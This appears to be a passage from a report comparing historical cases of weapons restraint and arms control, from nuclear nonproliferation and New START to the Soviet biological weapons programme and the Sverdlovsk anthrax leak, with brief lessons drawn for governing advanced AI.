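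Sanctions may also have worked, mostly by deterring countries from starting nuclear programmes. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Nicholas Miller argues that countries that depended on the United States no longer started programmes after Congress passed laws in the late 1970s that made American sanctions credible. On his account, North Korea, Pakistan and others that carried on under sanctions are the wrong cases to judge by, because only isolated governments with little to lose went ahead, and sanctions can't sway them. The introduction to an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book adds that the deterrent effect is very hard to observe, because leaders think about sanctions before they decide whether to pursue a bomb.

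Solingen and Miller both expect countries that depend on trade to forgo nuclear weapons. Solingen argues that their leaders have no use for the bomb, while Miller argues that the United States could badly damage their economies. South Korea and Taiwan help to separate the two explanations. Both had economies built on exports, yet both worked towards a bomb in the 1970s until the United States put pressure on them. Coercion seems the better explanation, at least for those two countries.

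*Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) describes the regime as something like a cartel. The United States and the Soviet Union both preferred a world with few nuclear powers, so they cooperated to keep others out, using threats and offers of civilian technology. The timing of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this account. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Boudreaux's argument that the treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, had failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance.

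Weakness can also keep a country from getting nuclear weapons. *The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies each potential nuclear state by the threats it faced, its strength relative to its enemies and the protection its allies gave it. In Monteiro and Debs's theory, a weak state without a protector may want the bomb most and be least able to get it, because a stronger enemy can attack before the bomb is ready.

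### Whether the treaty made a difference

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty itself. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections, and that only North Korea has left. But countries choose whether to join. If the countries that signed were those that never wanted nuclear weapons, they would have the same record even if the treaty had no effect. Statistical studies have struggled with this selection problem. Of 13 studies discussed in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

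*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, is the most careful attempt to separate the effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty from other differences between members and non-members. They treated each country in each year as a separate case. They estimated how likely the country was to have ratified the treaty, given what is known about it, and paired similar cases in which one country was a member and the other was not. They then compared how often the two groups pursued nuclear weapons. The estimated chance that a country would pursue the bomb in a given year was 6.65 percent outside the treaty and 1.14 percent inside it. If those rates stayed constant for ten years, the chance that a country would pursue the bomb at some point would be about 50 percent outside the treaty and 11 percent inside it.

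That is a large difference, but matching can only account for what researchers can measure, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has every reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that such hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. CSIS considers the study the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that statistics cannot settle the question because no one can assign countries to the treaty at random. The small number of nuclear programmes adds to the uncertainty, since reclassifying a few can change a study's findings.

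Even if the treaty had a real effect, that would not show how freely countries accepted it. Some joined because an ally insisted. Later leaders may have regretted joining but found that expelling the inspectors would reveal their plans. The treaty constrained such countries, but they had not simply decided that the bomb was a bad idea.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It began work on nuclear explosives in the early 1970s, officially for mining and construction. It had plenty of uranium and developed its own enrichment method, so exporters had little leverage over it. During the decade, Soviet-backed Cuban troops arrived in nearby Angola, and apartheid (the government's system of white minority rule) had left South Africa with almost no allies.

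In August 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert. The Soviet government told the United States, and both superpowers and several other governments pressured South Africa into abandoning the site. This is a good example of the cooperation that Coe and Vaynman describe. South Africa continued its weapons programme, though, and by the end of the 1980s it had six simple bombs and had begun a seventh. If an invasion threatened, it planned to reveal the bombs to Western governments, hoping to frighten them into helping.

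F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in September 1989 and soon ordered the destruction of the country's nuclear bombs. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, but de Klerk did not tell the public about the weapons until 1993. Inspectors then used years of operating records from the enrichment plant to compare the uranium it had produced with the uranium that remained, and found no sign that any was missing. This check was possible only because the government wanted the inspectors to succeed.

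De Klerk had good reasons for the decision. Cuba had agreed in December 1988 to withdraw from Angola, and the Cold War was ending, so the threat had largely disappeared. The bombs were hindering trade and normal diplomatic relations. Some observers also suspect that the white government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the majority government likely to follow it.

South Africa's disarmament under de Klerk was unilateral restraint. No foreign power forced him to act, and no rival gave up anything in return, although sanctions had made isolation more damaging. But South Africa gave up the bomb when it had the least need for one. The same self-interest had led its leaders to build it ten years earlier, when they felt threatened.

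### North Korea

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not let inspectors begin work until 1992. It told them that it had separated a small amount of plutonium, about 90 grams, on one occasion. The IAEA's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had done so several times and might have much more plutonium than it had declared. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it was leaving the treaty, then suspended its departure the day before it would have taken effect.

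The 1994 Agreed Framework with the United States froze North Korea's plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors less suited to making weapons material. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of a secret effort to enrich uranium, for which Khan's network had supplied technology. The oil deliveries stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and it withdrew from the treaty on 10 January 2003, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The History of Nuclear Proliferation*. It tested its first bomb in October 2006 and five more by the end of 2017.

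Verification worked in North Korea. Inspectors caught its false declaration within months from very small physical traces, but it was hard to decide how to respond. An attack risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul. Sanctions could do little to a country that hardly traded, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse.

By the time de Klerk gave up South Africa's bombs, the country no longer faced a serious enemy, and he wanted it to rejoin the world economy. North Korea's leaders had lost their Soviet protector, faced the United States, and feared that opening the economy might end their rule. Sagan's security model and Solingen's theory both predict what each country did, so we can't tell which theory is right by comparing the two countries.

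### Iran and the state of the treaty in 2026

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows its members to enrich uranium, and Iran has used this permission to come very close to a bomb while remaining a member. Iran says its programme is peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it ran an organised weapons programme until 2003. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026.

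Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that inspectors have not been allowed back into the bombed sites and since June 2025 have been unable to check a stockpile of 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. At 60 percent, the stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly ten bombs by the IAEA's measure of 25 kilograms each. The agency's guidelines call for checking such material every month. Iran said in November 2026 that talks on inspections could not proceed while the American president was threatening further attacks.

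Inspectors have never visited one site. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, but the bombing began that day. The agency still doesn't know exactly where the plant is. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" at a meeting of the agency's board on 19 November. Four days later, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported that Iranian members of parliament had drafted several bills to leave the treaty and were waiting for the country's leaders to decide.

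The bombing destroyed much of the programme but also left the inspectors knowing far less about what remained. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Israel's destruction of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 turned a hesitant Iraqi effort into a determined and secret one. Force can delay a weak country for years, but it may also persuade its leaders that they need nuclear weapons.

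The treaty's 191 members meet every five years to review it. The 2026 conference, which ended in May, was the third in a row to close without an agreed document, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). In *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, Flatoff and Kimball (2026) trace the failure largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States insisted on keeping it, while Iran rejected it and complained that the text no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear sites.

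The five recognised nuclear powers were an obstacle too, along with Iran. They agreed on little else, but they worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames their reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. The treaty remains in force, but its bargain looks more one-sided than it did in 1968, and a country that left now could easily use other countries' conduct as an excuse.

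### How much was chosen and how much imposed

The 25 nuclear states Kennedy warned of never emerged, partly because many governments didn't want the bomb badly enough. Fourteen of Bleek's 31 countries stopped before starting a programme. Sweden got much further and could probably have built a bomb in the 1960s, but decided that it would cost too much and might make the country a target. Sweden belonged to no alliance, so no ally could threaten to withdraw protection. Decisions like this support the idea that self-interest alone can restrain a state.

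Free choice explains much less about the countries that wanted the bomb most. West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan gave up under pressure from a protector they depended on. Iraq lost its programme after a military defeat, and Libya surrendered its own after years of sanctions and the exposure of its supplier. The countries that finished their bombs after 1970 either were outside the treaty or, like North Korea, had left it, and none of them had a protector that was both able and willing to stop them. This count is rough, but imposed restraint seems to have decided most of the difficult cases.

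The countries that pressured others not to build nuclear weapons did little to limit their own arsenals. When the Cold War ended, Robichaud notes, the United States and the Soviet Union still had 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Pressure worked on weaker countries because they depended on a stronger one for protection, trade or technology, and because fissile material is difficult to make in secret. A club of leading AI developers might keep others out in a similar way, at least if it controlled a chokepoint comparable to fissile material, but no stronger power would restrain the club's own members.

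Robichaud is more hopeful, and asks whether a norm of caution could develop around recursively self-improving AI as it did around nuclear weapons. He acknowledges that the nuclear taboo took hold only after people had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Even so, four more countries had nuclear weapons within twenty years of the bombings.

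## When have the leading powers declined to build a weapon within their reach?

During the Cold War, no stronger power could make the United States or the Soviet Union give up a weapon. Like the leading AI developers today, each had to decide, alone or with its rival, whether to build what its scientists proposed. The two earliest cases, both from when the atomic bomb was still new, were failures of restraint.

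### The Baruch Plan

At the start of 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it expected others to follow. The U.S. State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), largely the work of the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, proposed to prevent this by dividing atomic work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. An international authority would carry out the dangerous ones itself, including uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production, and countries could do the rest. This would have made cheating easier to spot, because any national enrichment plant would have been illegal, whatever its purpose.

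Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, kept the proposed authority and added punishments. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a cable from Australia's foreign minister to his government, quotes Baruch's list of offences, which ran from illegally possessing a bomb to seizing one of the authority's plants. The permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their veto to escape punishment. The United States would surrender its lead in stages, and only if the others signed and gave up their veto in these matters. According to Time's *Faces to the Sun*, delegates privately called the veto clause unrealistic.

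Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. He wanted an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, as the American ambassador in Moscow noted in a telegram (Smith, 1946). Only the United States had any, so it would have disarmed before inspections were set up. Under Baruch's version, the Soviet Union would have stopped work on its own bomb and opened its territory to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs.

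Gromyko rejected the American plan on 24 July. Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Flatly Rejects Baruch Plan at United Nations* (2021), an account sympathetic to Moscow, stresses that the proposed body would have decided by majority vote, outside the Security Council, and that the United States could count on the majority. The United States did have a majority on 30 December, when the UN's atomic commission adopted the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, according to a New York Herald Tribune story reprinted in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council.

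Hatz reports that Boudreaux draws a lesson for AI from the Baruch Plan, which is that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one nation's technological lead. That is probably right, but fairer terms might not have saved the plan. The Soviet papers in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Stalin already had a bomb programme, which tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949.

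### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet test led some American scientists and officials to call for a much more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. It uses an atomic bomb, which splits heavy atoms, to set off fusion between light ones, and its designers can increase its power by adding fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme, asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of senior scientists chaired by Oppenheimer, whether the country should build one.

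The eight members of the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee who met in October 1949 all opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, even though they thought it had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years. Their reasons were both military and moral. Few targets other than large cities were big enough to need such a bomb, and the reactors that made its tritium (a rare form of hydrogen) could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs. If the Soviet Union built the weapon first, they thought, the United States could retaliate with the atomic bombs it already had. Six of them wrote that the hydrogen bomb might become a weapon of genocide and that nobody should ever produce it, and they hoped that American restraint would set an example.

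The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed asking other countries to promise not to build it either. They thought the promise could work without inspectors, because nobody could develop the bomb without testing it and other countries would probably detect the test.

On 31 January 1950, President Truman rejected advice against developing the hydrogen bomb. People in the room recalled that the final meeting took seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, his advisers said they could, and he concluded that the United States had no choice. The United States tested its first hydrogen device on 1 November 1952, with about 700 times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion on 12 August 1953, and one comparable to the American design in November 1955.

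Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness and gone ahead anyway. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have waited safely, because it had far more atomic bombs and could have caught up after a Soviet test. They could both be right, in which case restraint would not have stopped the Soviet Union but would have done little harm to American security. Truman had to decide without knowing any of this, three months after his advisers told him the hydrogen bomb could probably be built.

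The obstacle to restraint was that Truman wanted the hydrogen bomb because a rival might get it. Verification was a lesser problem, since Fermi and Rabi had a plausible way to do it. Fear of a rival is also a motive for building recursively self-improving AI, but hardly for building a system that might abandon its goals.

### Missile defence

The two powers showed more restraint over missile defenses, which each suspected would make it less safe. A country that could shoot down most of an enemy's missiles might be tempted to strike first and rely on its defenses to stop the few that survived. The enemy would respond by building more missiles.

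The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two defended sites each, and a later protocol cut this to one, with no more than 100 interceptors. The Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. The United States shut its only site, in North Dakota, in 1976, within months of completing it.

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up little by limiting missile defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Interceptors were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them with extra warheads and decoys. Both countries relied instead on their existing ability to retaliate. Compliance was also fairly easy to check, because a nationwide defence needed enormous radars that satellites could photograph. In 1983 American satellites found one near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation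 in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The United States also refrained from building space-based defences such as Brilliant Pebbles, a plan for swarms of small interceptors in orbit. Maas's Verfassungsblog essay cites treaty commitments and concern about risks as reasons. Cost and the end of the Cold War probably mattered too.

The treaty lasted 30 years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, saying that the United States needed to defend itself against attacks by terrorists and by hostile states that had a few missiles. Russia was too weak to punish the United States for leaving. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the American defence think tank CNAS, counts the treaty among agreements that succeeded until technology or politics changed.

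### Weather and blinding lasers

From 1967 to 1972 the United States flew more than 2,600 cloud-seeding missions over supply routes in Southeast Asia, hoping to lengthen the monsoon and turn the roads to mud. Nobody established how much extra rain the missions produced. Ordinary bombing disrupted the routes more predictably, so the United States lost little when it agreed to stop.

The Environmental Modification Convention of 1977 bans hostile changes to the environment that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, but it does not forbid research. It has no inspectors, and complaints go to the Security Council, where the permanent members can use their veto. No government is publicly known to have broken it in 49 years.

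Embarrassment and poor results seem to explain the end of the American programme better than treaties, which Maas's essay credits. The last flights took place in July 1972, days after the New York Times described the operation and five years before governments signed the convention. The treaty may still have discouraged anyone from trying again.

Governments banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. A Chinese company was already marketing one in 1995, and the US Army cancelled another that October, the month governments agreed on the ban. The ban covers lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers to find the range of a target, guide bombs or dazzle an enemy temporarily.

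The ban on blinding lasers has held for 31 years. CNAS attributes this partly to the ban's narrow scope, because it still allows dazzlers, which give soldiers much the same advantage on the battlefield. CNAS also acknowledges that it isn't obvious why being blinded is worse than being killed. Nobody inspects laser factories, but widespread use of the weapons would be hard to hide because it would leave many soldiers with burned retinas.

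### Teller's bomb

In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller, the leading advocate of the hydrogen bomb, proposed one with a yield of 10 gigatons, equal to 10 billion tons of TNT. That is 200 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested, which the Soviet Union exploded in 1961, and by Maas's figure about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. When Teller's laboratory described the idea to the General Advisory Committee, Rabi dismissed it as an advertising stunt, and the United States never built it.

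Such a bomb would have been an inefficient weapon. The distance at which a blast destroys buildings grows roughly with the cube root of the yield, so the area destroyed grows with the yield to the power of two thirds. Teller's bomb, 10,000 times as powerful as a one-megaton bomb, would have flattened about 460 times the area. Ten thousand separate one-megaton bombs could have flattened more than 20 times as much as Teller's bomb. They would also have fit on missiles and aircraft, and their owner could have chosen how many to use. Both powers built large numbers of smaller warheads and made them more accurate.

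No treaty banned the bomb and nobody had to verify that others weren't building it, although a test would have been impossible to hide. The restraint has lasted for more than 70 years. It was hardly restraint in the full sense, because governments had little reason to want a weapon whose fallout would have reached their allies and perhaps their own countries. That lack of motive also makes this case the closest match to the claim that nobody would deliberately build an AI that chooses its own goals. The case supports that claim as long as the AI's builder sees the danger and has nothing to gain by accepting it.

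### The nuclear-powered cruise missile

The United States also abandoned a missile it had come much closer to building. From 1957 its engineers worked on a cruise missile that would draw in air, heat it in a nuclear reactor and blow it out the back. It would have flown close to the ground at about three times the speed of sound, dropping hydrogen bombs along its route. In May 1964 the engineers ran a full-size engine on the ground in Nevada for about five minutes. The Pentagon cancelled the project that July.

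Maas's essay lists such missiles among projects that the United States gave up because of risks and treaty commitments. The risks were serious, since the engine would have left radioactive material in its exhaust and nobody had found a good place to fly a missile that might go out of control. But no treaty banned it in 1964, and by then the United States had ballistic missiles that could reach the Soviet Union in about half an hour and that nobody could shoot down. The new missile would have added danger and expense while doing little that ballistic missiles couldn't.

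The United States has not returned to the idea in 62 years, but its decision did not bind other countries. In March 2018 President Putin announced that Russia was developing a nuclear-powered cruise missile, the Burevestnik. He justified it by citing the American exit from the ABM Treaty and concern about American missile defences (Liang and Karamitsu, 2025, *Russia Tests Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile, Torpedo*). A prototype exploded in August 2019 and killed five specialists. The Russian military says a Burevestnik flew 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours on 21 October 2025.

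*Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (The Barents Observer, 2026) reports that Norway's military intelligence later confirmed the flight. The missile's reactor probably heats the passing air directly, as the American engine did, so each test may release radioactive material. In August 2026 Russia moved aircraft and ships to the area around its Arctic test site, apparently to prepare for more tests.

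Russia does not seem to have needed the missile, since it has plenty of ballistic missiles. Even after the 2025 flight, Putin said that his forces still had to work out how to use the new weapon. Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, told the New York Times that it was "not a terribly useful system" (reprinted in The Nightly as *Vladimir Putin says Russia now has nuclear-powered missile*). An American nuclear attack would target its launch pads before it could take off. He thinks its purpose is political, and told The Moscow Times (2025) that it lets the Russian president say that American defences cannot stop all of his weapons.

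Russia spent years on a weapon with little military value, and continued after it had killed some of the people working on it. This is a problem for any argument that starts from what a sensible government would want. A government might build a goal-revising AI for similarly poor reasons, such as prestige or the wish to have something no other country has.

### New START and what followed

Most agreements between the two powers limited the number of nuclear weapons but let both keep building them. The last was New START, signed in 2010. It allowed each country to deploy up to 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, and to have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, according to The Signal's *Trump calls for new nuclear arms treaty as New START expires* (2026). The treaty did not cover smaller, short-range nuclear weapons, of which Russia has many more than the United States.

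New START's verification was unusually thorough. The United States and Russia exchanged data about their forces. Because satellites can be used to count silos but not the warheads inside them, each country could also send inspectors to the other's bases up to 18 times a year to count the warheads on a missile.

Inspections and information sharing ended long before the limits did. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, and the following month it stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). For almost three years, each side had to rely on its own intelligence and the other's assurances.

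In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year beyond its expiry. President Trump called this a good idea, but his government never formally replied, and the treaty lapsed on 5 February 2026. For the first time in decades, no binding agreement limited the two largest arsenals. Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would respect the old limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*).

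That promise could last, because both sides would rather avoid a race and neither has to start one. But each must believe that the other is keeping to the limits, and neither can now count the other's warheads. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear risks, warns that without inspections and regular contact, both are more likely to plan for the worst. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, told senators that if a race began, Russia could add warheads to its missiles faster than the United States could.

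Little has replaced the treaty. In late September the Kremlin said that arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*, 2026). Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limits, though Xi did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). Putin said that the statement set no ambitious goals (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Three days after the summit, Militarnyi reported that Russia had begun deploying a new heavy missile (*Russia Begins Combat Deployment of RS-28 Sarmat Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles*,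 2026).

China is a major obstacle to nuclear arms limits. It has little reason to accept them while it is still catching up. It has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia each have more than 5,000, according to The Brandon Sun's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one year extension of New START* (2026) reports that American opponents of the treaty argued it kept the United States from deploying enough weapons to deter Russia and China together.

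Two rivals can agree on equal numbers of warheads, but three may find that no numbers satisfy them all. If the United States insists on as many warheads as Russia and China combined, and Russia insists on as many as the United States and China combined, they can agree only if China has none. An agreement between the two leading AI developers could face a similar problem if a third was catching up and each leader wanted to stay ahead of both the others.

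## Why did the ban on biological weapons hold in some countries and fail in the Soviet Union?

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would never use biological weapons and would destroy those it had, and he asked for nothing in return. The Soviet Union later signed a treaty making the same promise but secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

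### The American renunciation

The United States had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. By the late 1960s a plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, could produce the agents of several diseases, including anthrax, which is usually fatal if inhaled and untreated. In trials in the Pacific, aircraft sprayed live bacteria upwind of boats carrying caged monkeys, and many of the monkeys fell ill. *Biological warfare*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that Nixon ended the programme just when 25 years of effort had finally produced results.

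Biological weapons still had serious military drawbacks. Infected soldiers can fight for days before they feel ill, sunlight kills many germs, and a change of wind can carry them back to the army that released them. The United States also had nuclear weapons. When the speechwriter William Safire asked whether the country should keep some germs as a deterrent, Nixon replied that it would never use them and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. His advisers also worried that poorer countries would learn from American research how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, and the United States, with the strongest army and the most money, had little to gain from that.

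Nixon also had political reasons to give up biological weapons. In March 1968 about 6,000 sheep died in Utah after the army tested nerve gas nearby, and many people at home and abroad objected to American use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam. Giving up biological weapons won Nixon some goodwill, and he kept the tear gas and herbicides, which his generals valued more. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, had wanted to keep the biological weapons too, but the defence secretary and the president's science advisers opposed keeping them.

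Nixon did not wait for the Soviet Union because none of these reasons depended on what it did. Truman had believed that the United States would need a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union had one, but Nixon did not think that Soviet biological weapons required the United States to have its own. He could therefore stop unilaterally and would lose little if the Soviet Union cheated. Waiting would have meant years of argument over inspections. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living things produce. The United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years but continued research on defence against biological attack.

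### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. Nearly 190 countries now belong to it. Members may not develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins of types or in quantities that they cannot justify for peaceful or protective purposes, or equipment for delivering them as weapons. They also may not pass any of these to anyone else. Whether an activity is legal usually depends on its purpose, so a laboratory may grow a strain of anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb.

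Somebody therefore has to find out what a laboratory is for, but the treaty gives nobody that job. A member that suspects another of cheating can raise the matter with that country or complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto. The original British draft would have banned research and allowed on-site inspections, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both provisions when they negotiated the final text, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), testimony to Congress based on the history Leitenberg wrote with Raymond Zilinskas.

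The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does have inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, watch countries destroy the weapons they declare, and visit chemical factories. Syria joined in 2013, under threat of American air strikes, after a nerve gas attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. By the following year, the inspectors had verified the destruction of its declared stockpile. *Chemical Security Is National Security* (Koblentz, 2026) recounts that President Bashar al-Assad nevertheless went on using chemical weapons. Some of his forces' attacks used chlorine, which any country may own for treating water, while others used nerve gas that he was supposed to have given up. Investigators later traced several attacks to his air force, but neither their findings nor the inspections stopped him. Syria started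 to clear up the remaining weapons only after rebels overthrew him in December 2024. Koblentz warns that the United States has since halted its funding for such work.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union began work on biological weapons in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had a programme. At the end of 1971, with the treaty almost ready to sign, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a huge expansion. The older programme had bred tougher and more virulent germs by ordinary selection. The new one would use molecular genetics, which was just becoming possible, to do this faster and to make germs that could resist an enemy's vaccines and antibiotics.

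Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that developed vaccines and other medical products. It did make some, which helped the deception. Staff who needed a better explanation were told that the secret work was for defence against foreign germs, and far fewer people knew that the aim was to make weapons. The ministries of defence, agriculture and health ran other parts of the programme, which had 40 to 50 research, development and production sites in all and a testing ground on an island in the Aral Sea. A Strategic Studies Quarterly review of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's book *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* puts the total staff at 65,000. Only a small minority were specialists in dangerous germs, and the Federation of American Scientists counts 1,000 to 2,000 of them at Biopreparat.

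The Soviet programme relied less on stored weapons than on the ability to make them quickly. At least seven or eight plants were ready to switch to weapons production if a major war with the United States seemed near, and together they could have begun making thousands of tons within a year. Inspectors would not have found a stockpile of that size.

By 1990 Soviet scientists had tested 13 agents for use as weapons, along with the means of delivering them. Defectors described research on about 50, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*, and said that from 1984 Biopreparat's top priority was altering germs such as plague to resist Western antibiotics. Yet the stockpiled weapons still contained ordinary strains. Leitenberg found no evidence for the often repeated claim that the Soviet Union had put germs on intercontinental missiles. Its bombers could spray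 germs or drop them in bomblets over Europe or China. But after almost twenty years of expanding the program, the Soviet Union could reach only the Alaskan part of its main enemy, the United States, with these weapons.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, began to die of anthrax. The government blamed meat from infected animals. American intelligence suspected an accident at Compound 19, a military microbiology facility in the south of the city, but the Soviet Union denied it, and the treaty gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

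The bad-meat explanation survived for years partly because it was plausible. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and in 1988 two Soviet doctors toured the United States with detailed figures for 96 cases, most of them supposedly caught by eating bad meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged the White House to give up biological weapons in 1969, doubted the accident theory. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that one reason was that an American professor living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual.

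Meselson finally got permission to investigate in Sverdlovsk in 1992. The KGB, the Soviet secret police, had confiscated the hospital records, so his team used gravestones, interviews with families, autopsy notes and a government list drawn up to compensate relatives. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. The official list had 68 names, but the team removed three because new examinations of preserved tissue did not support a diagnosis of anthrax, and added one unidentified man.

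Next they worked out where the patients had been during the day in the first week of April. Of the 66 they could place, 60 had been inside a strip about four kilometres long that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages further along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. Five of the patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes inside the strip, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and hardly ever did so again that month, a match that bad meat would not explain.

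The team also estimated how much had escaped. About 2 percent of the workers in a pipe factory nearly three kilometres downwind had died. If 8,000 spores are enough to kill half of the people who inhale them, and people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys do, nine spores would kill 2 percent. That dose at the factory implies a leak of about four billion spores, weighing a few milligrams. Assuming that small doses are less deadly, the estimate is 150 times larger but still less than a gram.

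Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. He also said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city. That seems too high. If the death rate across the city of 1.2 million had matched the pipe factory's, about 24,000 people would have died, which would still have made it one of the worst industrial accidents ever.

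The self-interest argument for restraint depends on builders avoiding a technology that threatens them first. The anthrax accident at Compound 19 killed people who lived inside the compound, but the Soviet officials who decided how to respond lived 1,400 kilometres away in Moscow. They hid the accident, continued the programme and moved anthrax production to a remote plant in Kazakhstan.

### How the secret came out

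Western governments learned the size of the programme from defectors. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. He described a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Alibek defected in 1992 and supplied much of the remaining detail.

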